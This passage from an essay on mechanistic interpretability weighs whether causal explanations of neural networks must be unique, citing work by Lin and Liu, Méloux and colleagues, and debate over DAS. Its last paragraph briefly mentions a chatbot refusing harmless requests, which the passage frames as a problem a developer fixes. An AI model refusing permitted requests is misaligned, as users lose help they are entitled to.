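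Some researchers may reply that interpretability is engineering and that a useful explanation needs no such justification. Lin and Liu answer that their rule applies only to papers that make causal claims. They also accept that the required section could turn into boilerplate and ask reviewers to look for specific assumptions and tests.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) take seriously the view that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict or control a network. Defenders of DAS answered Makelov's criticism similarly, arguing that DAS explanations remained useful for prediction and control. If uniqueness does matter, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify each omitted component by its causal effect. They doubt that such criteria will always produce a single explanation, and note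 that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

How much uniqueness matters depends on the claim. A developer who wants a chatbot to refuse fewer harmless requests needs one change that works on the requests users send, even if other changes would work too. To claim that disabling a circuit removes a behaviour altogether, the developer also has to rule out other ways the network could produce it, including ways that none of the test prompts triggered.
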